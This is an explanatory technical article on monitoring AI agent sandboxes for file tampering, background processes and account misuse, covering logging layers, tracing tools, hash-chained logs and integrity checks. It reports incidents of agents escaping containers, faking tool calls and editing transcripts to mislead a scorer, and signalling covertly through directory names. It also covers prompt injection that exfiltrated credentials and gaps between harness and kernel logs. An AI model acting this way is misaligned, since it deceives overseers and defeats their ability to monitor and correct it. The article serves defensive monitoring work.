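# Monitoring AI agent sandboxes for file tampering, background processes and unusual account activity

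## What an agent sandbox is and what its monitoring looks for

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command shell, that acts over many steps to complete a task. Agents that write software usually run it in a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, that limits what the agent's code can reach. Sandbox monitoring means recording what happens there and checking the records for actions that the task does not explain. Companies that use agents monitor their sandboxes, as do laboratories and institutes that test models for dangerous capabilities.

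Most of the techniques come from older computer security, where operators have run untrusted programs in isolation for decades. An agent differs from those programs in that it chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody can list its behaviour in advance. The choices sometimes go wrong. Between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorized actions during training or evaluation, by the count of a security vendor's co-founder in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

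### From tool call to process

A language model produces text and cannot run anything by itself. Some of that text is a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, for example "shell" and a command that starts a project's tests. A separate program, the harness, reads the call, carries it out and returns the result to the model. The harness also keeps the transcript, an ordered record of the messages, tool calls and results of one run (one attempt at one task).

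In Inspect, the open-source testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the harness sits outside the sandbox. When a model calls the shell tool, the tool's own code runs in the harness's process, and according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, only the command that this code passes to a function named `exec()` enters the container. The command runs there as a process and makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel to do things such as open a file or start another program. When the command finishes, `exec()` returns its output to the harness, which adds it to the transcript. The physical or virtual machine that all of this runs on is called the host.

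Some of an agent's tool calls never touch the sandbox. Inspect's web search, for example, runs outside it, so cutting the container off from the network has no effect on the search. A single call can also start many processes. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reported that Sysdig, a security vendor, counts about seven processes for every action in an agent's own log. That is an early figure from a company selling the tool that counts them, and the ratio must vary a great deal with the task, but it is hard to dispute that processes outnumber logged actions. The transcript may also lack part of what a command printed. By default, Inspect limits output to 10 MB, and its built-in sandboxes keep only the end of anything longer while still reporting success.

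The container also keeps running after the command finishes. A typical Inspect configuration starts the container with a command that only keeps it from exiting. Later tool calls run in the same container, so any process an earlier call left running is still there. Inspect removes the container when the task ends, unless the operator has turned off clean-up, which people do to debug an agent.

Some designs put the harness inside the sandbox. Anthropic first built Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, with the whole agent loop in a virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company later moved the loop out because any failure while the machine started made the product unusable. Putting the harness inside also affects monitoring, because the program that writes the transcript then runs on the same machine as the code the transcript describes.

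### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the host's Linux kernel gives a restricted view of the system and a limited share of its resources. All containers on a host share its kernel, which is their main weakness. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for agents, describes a kernel bug in one container as a bug in all of them. The shared kernel also makes containers easy to monitor, because it handles every system call and a recorder on the host can see each process start. The lighter sandboxes that coding agents use on a developer's own machine, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, share the host's kernel too. Their limits apply to any script or subprocess that a command starts, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*.

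A container with a user-space kernel adds a layer between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel. The best-known example is gVisor, an open-source program that intercepts the code's system calls and handles them with its own reimplementation of Linux. In an example from its documentation, a process requests its own identification number, and gVisor looks the number up in a private table and replies without passing the request to the host's kernel. A process list on the host will not show the sandboxed processes. Some system calls cause gVisor to make its own calls to the host, but the two don't match one to one, so a recorder on the host captures gVisor's activity, and the agent's has to be inferred from it. gVisor has its own monitoring feature for this reason. The extra layer also slows the sandbox somewhat. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports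 that it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection and 20 to 40 percent to sequential file reads, which is small compared with the half-second to three seconds the model took to answer.

A virtual machine goes further and runs its own complete kernel, with a separate filesystem and process table, on hardware that the host simulates or partitions. This can hide activity inside the virtual machine from security software on the host. Companies evaluating Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their endpoint security software could not monitor activity inside it. The software detected only the virtual machine, as a single opaque process. Anthropic responded by letting administrators fetch event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

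| Sandbox | Which kernel answers the agent's system calls | What an ordinary process list on the host shows |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | Each process of the agent |
| Container with a user-space kernel | A substitute running as a program on the host | The substitute kernel, without the agent's processes |
| Virtual machine | Its own | The virtual machine as a whole |

Practitioners usually rank the virtual machine as the strongest boundary. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), for instance, describes a set-up that falls back on containers only when the agent needs the graphics processor. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualization hardware alone does little to determine how strong the boundary is, because much depends on what the host exposes to the guest. The argument is fair, though gVisor has an obvious interest in making it.

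Sandbox monitoring only works if the agent is running in a sandbox. In an informal survey of 68 coding agent users, Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, found that fewer than 40 percent ran their agents in one. He recruited respondents from his own network and a university course, and treats the result as anecdotal. An agent can also run unsandboxed because its sandbox fails to start. When this happens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation. An administrator can make this a hard failure instead.

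### Prevention, logging, detection and response

Suppose an agent tries to send a file to an unknown address. A firewall blocks the connection, which is prevention, and records the attempt in a file, which is logging. Detection happens only when a program or a person reads that record and concludes that something is wrong. Response happens when somebody stops the run or revokes a credential. A sandbox can have any of these without the others, so one described as "monitored" may do little more than keep a log.

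*Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, describes the company's own set-up for agents that practise hacking. A hook rejects prohibited commands before they run, and an append-only log outside the agent's reach records the decision. Certain requests pause until a human approves them, and are refused if nobody does. Most of these measures are prevention and logging. The clearest example of detection is a smaller measure that flags an agent for review if it keeps hitting a resource limit.

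In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder found that a scoring scheme for agent sandboxes grades whether logs exist and how well they resist tampering, but not how fast an anomaly reaches a human. A system could score well even if an intrusion went unnoticed for days. An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how this speed could be measured. By the company's account in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, an alert came within 15 minutes of a model reaching the live internet, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later. These intervals measure how long detection took and how long the response then took to begin.

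Good prevention reduces the number of unwanted actions that monitoring has to detect. *Tracekit Box* keeps real credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a placeholder, which a proxy swaps for the real value on approved requests, so code that copies the placeholder cannot use it elsewhere. But prevention that relies on judgement lets some unwanted actions through. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93 percent of permission requests, and the classifier that now makes many of those decisions misses around 17 percent of what the company calls overeager actions. Monitoring has to detect the actions that prevention misses, as well as those that the rules permit but that fall outside the agent's task.

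### The three targets

That last category is the difficult one because someone must first define what the task permits. In October 2026 guidance, three US agencies asked operators to define each agent's intended boundaries and scope of action, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Two of the three monitoring targets are meaningless without that definition.

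**File tampering** is a change to a file outside what the task permits. It cannot mean any change, since a coding agent's job is to change files, often hundreds of them. Nor does the size of a change say much. UK AISI warns that an agent able to write to a shared directory on the host could alter the configuration file that sets up later sandboxes, and give future runs more privileges than the operator intended. That might take one line. (Inspect blocks writable shares of this kind by default.)

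**A background process** is a process that keeps running after the command that started it has returned. Unlike the other two definitions, this one is mechanical, so a recorder can apply it without knowing the task. But it also covers many harmless processes. For example, some of Inspect's own tools depend on a server that keeps running inside the container to store their state between calls, according to the package description on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Finding a background process therefore raises the question of who started it and why it is still running. The more serious possibility is persistence, where a program or user arranges to regain control after the session ends.

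**Unusual account activity** is the use or creation of an identity that the task does not explain. Identity here means anything a system accepts as proof of who is acting, including access tokens, keys and named user accounts. Much of the evidence is outside the sandbox, with the service that issued or accepted the token. The TechRadar column on the US guidance criticizes the agencies for listing the model, harness, host and network as places to monitor but leaving out identity, even though a deployed agent does much of its work through tokens and access grants. The author's company sells products in this area, but the criticism is sound, because a recorder watching processes and files may show only that a program contacted a permitted website.

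### A constructed example

Later sections will return to the following invented case. An operator gives an agent a software project in a container and the instruction "fix the failing test". The container holds a token for a package registry, a service that stores and distributes software packages, because the project has to download some private ones. The agent edits the source code and the test, starts a web server to try out the result and leaves it running, and finally uses the registry token to create a second token.

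| Act | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the source code | Plainly allowed | The task asks for it |
| Edits the test | Depends on the instructions | The test may be wrong, or it may be the standard that the code has to meet |
| Leaves a web server running | Depends on the instructions | Trying out the code is normal; whether the agent must clean up is for the operator to say |
| Creates a second token | Plainly forbidden | The operator supplied the first token for downloads, and the repair needs no new credential |

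The instruction "fix the failing test" helps little in judging the test edit, because it supports either reading. File permissions may not help either. CrowdStrike's baseline, for example, allows agents to write anywhere in their approved working directories, and a rule like that permits both edits unless the operator makes the test files read-only. The server matters less in a container that the harness deletes an hour later than on a developer's laptop. Deleting the container doesn't affect the second token, because the token exists at the registry.

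### Three causes, one trace

Monitoring can show what the agent did without showing why. The agent may have edited the test because the old version required a wrong result, which would be legitimate work. It may have been unable to fix the code and loosened the test so that it passed, which goes beyond the task. Or it may have followed an instruction that an outsider planted in a file it read, a technique known as prompt injection. The record of the file change could be identical in all three cases. The agent could also have created the second token without anyone intending harm, if it followed an outdated instruction in the project's setup guide, though creating the token would still be forbidden.

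There are documented examples of each of these causes. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It also describes an internal exercise on steering by outsiders, in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work and asked, among other steps, for a credentials file to be sent to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic says that when text returned by a tool has steered the agent, the log afterwards "just shows a successful, authorized API call".

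The harness can add traces of its own. By default, Inspect's `exec()` allows a sandbox to retry a command that timed out, up to twice. A command that starts a web server and never returns is likely to time out, so a single tool call may start two servers.

Prasakis calls the reason an agent turns hostile immaterial to his design, which seems right for containment, but the reason matters when classifying an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US guidance mentioned above, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the act, so prompt injection counts as instruction, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes. The same second token would therefore be a control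 incident only if nobody had prompted the act. The reason also affects the response, because an operator who suspects an outsider has to find the poisoned file and every other agent that read it, whereas one whose agent overstepped by itself has reason to doubt other runs of the same model. In either case, the operator should revoke both tokens first.

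## What to log, at which layer, and how to protect the logs

No single log would show all four acts in the constructed example. The transcript would contain both file edits and the command that started the web server, but only the operating system's records would show whether the server was still running an hour later. The second token would appear in the registry's log. It might also appear in the transcript if the agent created it with a plain command, but perhaps not if a script created it. To reconstruct the run, an investigator needs several logs and a way to match entries across them.

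### The layers and their fields

| Layer | Fields to record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, kept by the harness | Run and tool-call identifiers; model version; messages and available reasoning; tool name, arguments and result; start and end time of each call | What the operator asked for, what the agent requested and what came back | What a script or program did after it started |
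| Operating system inside the sandbox | Time; process and parent process; program, command line, user and exit status; path of each file written; destination of each connection | The effects of a command, including those of its child processes | The reason for the command |
| Host or hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) | Identifier and image of each container or virtual machine; start, stop and reset times; the host's own processes; changes of privilege | Escapes from the sandbox; resets that leave gaps in other logs | Most activity inside a virtual machine |
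| Network proxy | Time; sandbox; credential identifier; method and full address; bytes sent and received; allowed or refused | Attempts to leave the sandbox and the amount of data that left | Encrypted content; what a permitted service does with a request |
| Control plane | Account and token identifier; action; resource; source address; result | New accounts, tokens, permissions and machines | Which process in the sandbox made the request |
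| Shared services, such as package mirrors | Account and run; operation; full path; outside addresses that the service contacted; administrative changes | Writes by clients that should only read; requests relayed to the internet | Which run acted, if several share a credential |

The transcript shows the agent's instructions and, where the developer makes it available, its reasoning. Every action in it needs its own timestamp, which OpenAI's transcripts lacked in an investigation where timing mattered a great deal. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later gave about 1,300 transcripts to investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*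 (2026) reports that the transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but none for single actions, and that OpenAI considered it infeasible to reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

On Linux, system event recorders often use eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. Windows and macOS have equivalents. One eBPF recorder on the host can cover every container there, but a virtual machine needs a recorder inside it. That recorder is less protected, because code that gains administrator rights in the virtual machine can interfere with it. Recording file changes may also require a separate mechanism, such as a watch on chosen directories.

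The host needs its own log in case an agent gets out of the sandbox. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, on July 9 one agent gained root access (full administrator rights) to the virtual machine that held its sandbox. A recorder confined to the container could have missed what the agent did next. The host log should also include start, stop and reset times, because they explain gaps in other logs. Most of the transcripts that METR examined were missing a small amount of activity, partly because of container resets.

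The network proxy should log full addresses, not just site names. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged messages through the names of directories they created on an internal package mirror. A log of site names would have shown only that agents were contacting the mirror, which they had to do to install software. The proxy should also log refused requests, since a series of them may show an agent looking for a way out of the sandbox.

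Control-plane logs come from the cloud provider or whatever system issues accounts and machines. An alert from this layer led OpenAI to find its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to the package mirror. OpenAI has since begun setting up what it calls a common baseline of monitoring for identity, network and control-plane activity across its research environments, which suggests coverage had been uneven.

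The mirror ran Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and fetches new ones from the internet. OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, so an account name in the mirror's log was not enough to identify a run. METR instead traced messages to their senders by searching the transcripts for the actions that wrote them. A separate credential for each run would have made much of that work unnecessary. The mirror's log should also include the outside addresses it contacts for clients, because the agents reached the internet by making the mirror send requests for them.

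### Why a tool call differs from its effects

A tool-call log records what an agent asked to do and may contain very little about what happened next. Prempti, an experimental tool from the developers of the open-source security monitor Falco, is a clear example. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Falco, Prempti runs beside a coding agent and intercepts each tool call before the harness carries it out. It passes the tool's name, the command, the file path and the agent's working directory to Falco, whose rules allow the call, deny it or ask the user. In monitor mode, Prempti only logs the result. CNCF recommends starting in this mode to learn what an agent normally touches before blocking anything.

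If an agent writes, compiles and runs a C program, Prempti records the commands `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`, but not which files the program opens or where it connects. CNCF says that recording those details requires Falco's kernel recorder. A reader of the transcript could work out roughly what the program would do from the source code the agent wrote, but the transcript may not include the source code of a downloaded program. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that such traces can also miss child processes that run in the background.

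Holmwood (2026) measured the difference directly in *Mind the Gap*. Holmwood, who works at the endpoint security company Origin, ran Claude Code on a Windows machine and recorded the same tool calls in three places. A proxy captured the traffic between the harness and the model. A local receiver collected the harness's own event log, which Claude Code sends in the standard OpenTelemetry format. The Windows kernel logged process events.

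In the control run, the agent wrote a short text to a file and all three records agreed. Even so, the harness had not run the model's command as it stood. It had wrapped the command in a longer PowerShell script, which also wrote a temporary file of its own, and neither the network record nor the harness's log contained the wrapping. The harness's log also left out the command's output and gave only its size. (Claude Code can export output by another route, which was still in beta and which Holmwood did not test.)

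Holmwood then looked for commands that would make the records differ. When a command contained a variable, the network and harness records had the variable's name, while the kernel's record had the value that PowerShell substituted. In another test, the agent was supposed to save a sentence, but PowerShell ran part of it as a command and started the Windows calculator. The upper logs all contained the sentence, but they didn't show that a second program had run. Holmwood also gave the agent a dummy tool that only reported success. The harness logged a successful call, but the kernel recorded no process for it.

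In the calculator run, Holmwood counted 27 program starts that descended from Claude Code but matched no logged tool call. One was the calculator, and the harness had started the other 26 by itself, including version-control commands and a check for other editors and agents on the machine. Those 26 are probably harmless, but a monitor that flags every process missing from the transcript would raise 26 false alarms in a session with one tool call.

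Holmwood calls his examples contrived, and some worked only when the model failed to put quotation marks around the text. He recorded only process events, so the experiment provides no evidence about file reads or network connections at the kernel level. It does show that "success" in a harness log means only that the tool returned without reporting an error.

### AgentSight: recording from outside the agent

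System events have the opposite weakness, because they show that a process wrote a file but not the instructions that would help to decide whether it should have. AgentSight, an open-source tool, records both the events and the instructions without changes to the agent's program. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this method boundary tracing because it observes an agent where it must interact with the outside world, at the kernel and at its connection to the model.

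A library such as OpenSSL, running on the agent's own machine, encrypts prompts to the model and decrypts its replies. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the library's send and receive functions and copies each prompt just before encryption and each reply just after decryption, so it needs neither a proxy nor the keys. Other eBPF programs record process starts, opened files and network connections. To limit the volume of data, AgentSight tracks the agent and its descendant processes and, inside the kernel, discards events from all other processes.

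A separate program then matches the two streams using three clues:

- **Lineage:** the process that acted descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the action came shortly after a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply turns up again in a system call.

If the model replies with a command to fetch a certain page, and a process descended from the agent connects to that page's address 200 milliseconds later, then process ancestry, timing and address all link the two events. AgentSight writes the matched events to a structured log and sends it to a second language model, which is instructed to act as a security analyst and returns a written assessment with a confidence score.

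Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight in three cases, one of which was an attack. In the attack, they asked an agent to download and build a software project whose documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the analysing model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions did not fit the stated task. In another case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments, and the analysis identified the loop. In the last case, six agents worked on one code repository, and the 3,153 events that remained after merging showed that the agents sometimes held each other up by locking files.

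These cases show that the method can work, but the paper does not report how often it flags harmless runs or misses attacks.

AgentSight's time overhead is better documented. Zheng and colleagues timed three tasks with Claude Code, with three runs each with and without AgentSight. Bao, Liu and colleagues later timed it on similar tasks with five runs each (*AgentLoupe*, 2026).

| Task | Added time, Zheng and colleagues | Added time, Bao and colleagues |
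|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarizing a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both sets average 2.9 percent. The individual tasks differ a good deal, but much of that difference may be noise. The coding task in the first study took about 23 seconds, so 4.9 percent is roughly one second, and a model's response time can easily vary by more. Bao and colleagues also timed a cut-down version of their recorder, and compilation finished 0.1 percent faster with it than with no recorder. An overhead of a few percent seems a safe estimate, and few operators would reject monitoring because of it.

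Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Code on a server where the agent's loop and its commands ran together. But in evaluations where the harness runs outside the sandbox, as in Inspect, the process that runs a command may not descend from the process that talks to the model. The lineage clue would then be missing, and the kernel filter might discard the events the operator wanted.

### Joining the records

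AgentSight has to infer which action belongs to which reply because system events don't include an identifier for the tool call. Holmwood had the same problem with the kernel's record. He could match his network record to his harness log exactly because both contained Claude Code's identifier for the call, but the kernel's record had no such field, so he put a unique marker in the text of every command. That works in an experiment where the researcher chooses the commands.

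An operator who controls the harness has better options, as long as the identifiers are in place before the run starts:

- **Run:** the operator gives each run an identifier and attaches it to the container or virtual machine, so that every host and network record can carry it.
- **Tool call:** the harness logs the call's identifier together with the number of the process it started.
- **Process:** the recorder logs the process number, its parent, its start time and its container. The number alone is not enough, because the kernel reuses numbers and a process can have one number inside a container and another on the host.
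- **Account:** each run gets its own credentials, and the logs contain an identifier for each credential instead of the secret itself.

With these in place, an investigator could trace the second token in the constructed example back to its origin. The registry's log records the time, the new token and the token that created it. Since the operator issued that first token to only one run, the entry identifies the run. The proxy's log shows a connection from that run's container at that time, and the system events show which process opened it. The investigator could then follow that process's parents back to a command the harness started, and from there to the tool call. If a hundred runs had shared the registry token, the investigator would have started with little more than the time.

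Timestamps from different logs can be misleading when compared. For one tool call, Holmwood printed the harness's record, stamped 03:40:23.642 on August 12, and the kernel's, stamped 20:40:23.534 on August 11. The harness logged universal time, while the kernel log used local time, seven hours behind. After conversion, the two timestamps are about a tenth of a second apart, and the process started before the harness logged its result, as expected. These records came from a single machine. When the harness, proxy and registry run on different machines, a clock that is half a second off can reverse the apparent order of two events or push one of them outside a window like AgentSight's. Operators should therefore synchronize all machines to the same time source and log in universal time, with fractions of a second.

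No window helps if the effect comes hours later. In an example from Bao and colleagues, an agent schedules a recurring job and then exits. The system's scheduler starts the job an hour later, so the new process does not descend from the agent. Their tool, AgentLoupe, gives each exchange with the model a numbered label, which the kernel recorder passes from parent to child processes. When a labelled process writes a file, the recorder stores the label with that file's identity, and any process that later opens or runs the file inherits the label. AgentLoupe used this to trace a scheduled job's network connection back to the exchange that had set it up. In a second test, it linked a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a project file.

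With the labels, the total added time is between 4.5 and 8 percent. The labels can also spread too far, since a file that many processes read could tie all of them to one exchange. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a fresh label at each new independent prompt and keeping only a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often the labels link the wrong things or miss a real link. Their claim that AgentSight would fail on these two cases seems right, because it follows from how AgentSight works, but they list a side-by-side test as future work.

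### Volume, retention and secrets

Each of Holmwood's sessions with one tool call produced around 900 process events. That count covers the whole machine, so it includes Windows' own activity as well as Claude Code's. In the calculator run, Claude Code accounted for only 29 program starts, including the two that carried out the logged call. Holmwood left out file events partly because they would have added far more events.

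Filtering by process tree, as AgentSight does, removes most unrelated events, but it also removes the scheduled job in Bao and colleagues' example. A sensible compromise is to log every process start, file write and outgoing connection in the sandbox, including those from outside the agent's process tree, and to log file reads only for sensitive paths, such as those that hold credentials. A container that exists for one run has few unrelated processes to filter out.

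Logs cost money to analyze as well as to store. METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to search them. METR estimates that six days of this work used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. It also found the agents' analysis unreliable and hard to check. An operator who has joined the records beforehand can at least direct the analysis to the relevant few minutes of a run.

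How long to keep logs depends on how late an operator may discover a problem. In OpenAI's timeline, agents first wrote a file to the package mirror on April 20, 2026, and the alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, 90 days later. With a 30-day limit, records from the first two months would have been gone by then. It also matters to keep a copy of the affected storage when cleaning up. After an earlier compromise of the mirror, OpenAI took it offline on July 5 and preserved its storage before bringing up a rebuilt one. Operators can easily skip preserving the storage when people are waiting for the service to return.

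Keeping logs longer also means keeping the secrets in them longer. Command lines and web addresses can contain access tokens, command output can include whole configuration files, and a recorder of decrypted model traffic collects everything the user typed. The harness may let an operator choose what to log. Claude Code, for example, has separate settings for logging user prompts, tool details and tool content, and Holmwood switched on all three. If the content is needed, the collector can replace recognizable keys with identifiers before storing it.

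In OpenAI's incident, some agents left material for forging administrator credentials in a part of the mirror's cache that anyone could read. Later, on July 19, agents in a separate evaluation found it and used it to regain administrator access. A log containing live credentials would be just as useful to an agent that could read it.

Deleting personal data can conflict with keeping a complete record. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves or refuses agents' tool calls and encrypts the sensitive parts of each log entry. When someone has a right to deletion, the gateway clears the encrypted content but keeps the row, so anyone checking the log can still confirm that nobody removed the entry. This only works if the integrity check covers a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself.

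### Protecting the logs

A log that the agent can edit is weak evidence, so the first protection is to collect records outside the sandbox. Holmwood showed why by altering Claude Code's program file on disk, assuming an attacker already controlled the machine. One change made the harness log the wrong name for a file it wrote, and comparing its log with the network record exposed the mismatch. Another change altered the command after the harness had logged it. The harness's log and the network record then agreed, but both were wrong, and only the kernel's process record had the real file name. A remote operator who received only the harness's log and the network record would have had no reason to doubt them.

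For the same reason, the sandbox should hold no credential that can change stored records. Append-only storage lets a client add entries but not edit or delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on event logging also covers central collection, secure transport, protection against unauthorized changes and deletion, and timely ingestion. Timely ingestion matters here because the agent may be able to reach any record still waiting in the sandbox.

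Somebody has to administer the storage, however, and that person or a stolen administrator account could still change it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fixed-length string, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different string. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it. A fixed word, "GENESIS", takes the place of the missing hash at the start. Here is a short chain for the constructed example, with invented hashes of four characters where the real ones have 64:

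| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent edits the test | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent starts a web server | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | Agent creates a second token | b904 | 25fa |

Suppose someone changes entry 1 to "Agent reads the test". A checking program recalculates the hash and gets, say, e3d7, which does not match the stored 7c1e. If the forger also replaces the stored hash, it no longer matches entry 2, which still lists 7c1e as its previous hash. To hide the change, the forger must recalculate the hash of every entry from entry 1 to the end.

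Anyone with full write access can do that, because the hash function is public. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, since the two remaining entries still form a valid chain. Both changes can be detected if a copy of the latest hash, 25fa, is kept where the forger cannot reach it. Kodathala says that a complete rewrite of his own gateway's log is detectable only with such a copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if an operator keeps both the log and the chain, other people still have to trust the operator.

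Amazon's cloud service uses a related scheme for its control-plane logs. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that an hourly digest file lists the past hour's log files with their hashes and includes the previous digest's digital signature. The checking program works backwards through the digests, and if one is missing or invalid, AWS says the output gives the period that the program could not verify. Knowing the exact period helps investigators choose which other logs to consult.

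Hash chains don't help when records never arrive. An agent, a crash or a full disk can stop a recorder, and the log then looks as if nothing happened. Each source should therefore send a short signal at regular intervals, and the collector should raise an alert if the signals stop while the control plane still lists the sandbox as running. Without the control-plane check, every normal shutdown would trigger an alert. Sequence numbers, which Claude Code's event log includes, reveal gaps in the middle of a stream. Recorders can also log their own losses, as AgentLoupe does by marking messages it captured only in part. Comparing layers can also reveal failures. If a transcript shows ten minutes of shell commands with no matching process events, either a recorder has failed or the transcript is wrong.

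### Agents that altered their own records

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents knew, or could work out, how to produce the answers to their hacking tasks without completing the tasks as intended. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they did this. According to METR, this belief was mistaken, but it led many of them to look for ways to change what the transcripts showed.

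OpenAI's report confirms that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs, but says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors read.

METR's figures are hard to reconcile with that. At least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR says that agents altered outputs in "our actual transcripts", meaning the ones OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's graders and monitors may have read a different record, or OpenAI may have meant that no grade or alert changed as a result. Neither report resolves this. Both were published on the same day, METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside METR's remit.

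All the faked calls METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word returned another. At least 20 percent of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and METR considers that an underestimate. METR probably missed some faked calls too, since its automated search overlooked several cases the investigators knew about. The agents that explained their motive always aimed to mislead the automated scorer, never a human reader.

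METR saw no agent successfully edit a transcript after the fact, although it cannot rule this out. Some agents found that they could edit or delete log files inside their own containers, and correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copies. Keeping the authoritative copies outside the sandbox therefore gave the logs some protection.

It did not stop the faked calls, because they were false before the harness stored them. The agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out tool calls. Append-only storage or a hash chain would have preserved the false entries unchanged. The agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts, and an independent record of process starts could have shown which commands actually ran, if the recorder was somewhere the agents had not reached.

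## File tampering: finding changes and telling them from ordinary work

File integrity monitoring compares files with a trusted earlier state or records writes as they happen. Security teams use it to find unauthorized changes. It also works in an agent's sandbox, but there are far more legitimate changes to sort through.

### Four ways to find a change

An operator can find changed files by comparing their hashes with a saved list, called a manifest. Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford described this method in a 1994 paper on Tripwire, their integrity checker for Unix systems. Before the run, the operator hashes each file worth protecting and saves the paths and hashes in the manifest. A checking program later hashes the files again and reports every path whose hash differs, as well as files that have appeared or disappeared. A differing hash proves that the file's content changed between the two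 checks, but it doesn't show who changed it. The method also misses any file that has returned to its original content.

A manifest is of little use if the agent can rewrite it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a lockfile that lists hashes of agents' instruction files and similar resources and carries a stamp made with a key. By default the key is on the same machine, so a hostile process running as the same user could read it and forge a valid stamp. The paper therefore claims only that the stamp detects accidents, such as a bad merge. Both the manifest and the checking program belong outside the sandbox if they are meant to detect tampering by an agent.

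**Recording writes in the kernel.** Linux can report a write as it happens. The simplest tool, inotify, notifies a program that a file in a chosen directory has changed, but doesn't identify the process or user. With the kernel's audit system, the operator writes a rule for a path, and the kernel then logs each matching system call with the time, the process and its parent, the user, and whether the call succeeded. An eBPF recorder can collect the same details. Of the four mechanisms, only recording in the kernel can directly identify the process responsible.

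File watchers built for agents may record less than that. TanStack's *Observability (Advanced)*, the documentation of an open-source JavaScript library, describes a watcher whose events contain the type of change, the path and the time, but not the process or user. In Docker, it checks for changes periodically by running the `find` command instead of using kernel notices. By default it ignores the `.git` directory, so changes to a project's version history produce no events.

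**Comparing snapshots or container layers.** A container's filesystem consists of read-only layers from its image and one writable layer on top. When a process first changes a file from the image, the kernel copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. When a process deletes a file from the image, the kernel leaves a marker in the writable layer. The operator can list this layer to see what the run changed without preparing a manifest, and the list usually still includes files that the agent changed and then restored. It doesn't cover directories mounted from the host, which often contain the project itself, but a disk snapshot or a comparison with the last Git commit can cover them. None of these comparisons shows who made a change, and the only clue to the time is the file's modification date, which the file's owner can set to anything.

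A harness can narrow down when a file changed and what changed it by comparing files after every tool call. Ghosh (2026) did this in part of *Truthgate*, a study of cheating by coding agents. The harness hashed the workspace after each call, which let him identify the call behind each change, and signed the list of hashes outside the sandbox. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes building something similar into the filesystem, which would list the files that each command read or changed and let the user undo the changes.

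**Making files read-only or verifiable.** If the operator mounts a directory read-only, writes to it fail. The Linux feature fs-verity protects individual files. The kernel divides the file into blocks, hashes them and combines the hashes into one root hash. After that, the kernel refuses writes to the file and checks each block when a program reads it, so altered data causes a read error. Someone could still delete the file and put another in its place, so the reading program should compare the root hash with a trusted copy. A related feature, dm-verity, covers a whole read-only disk.

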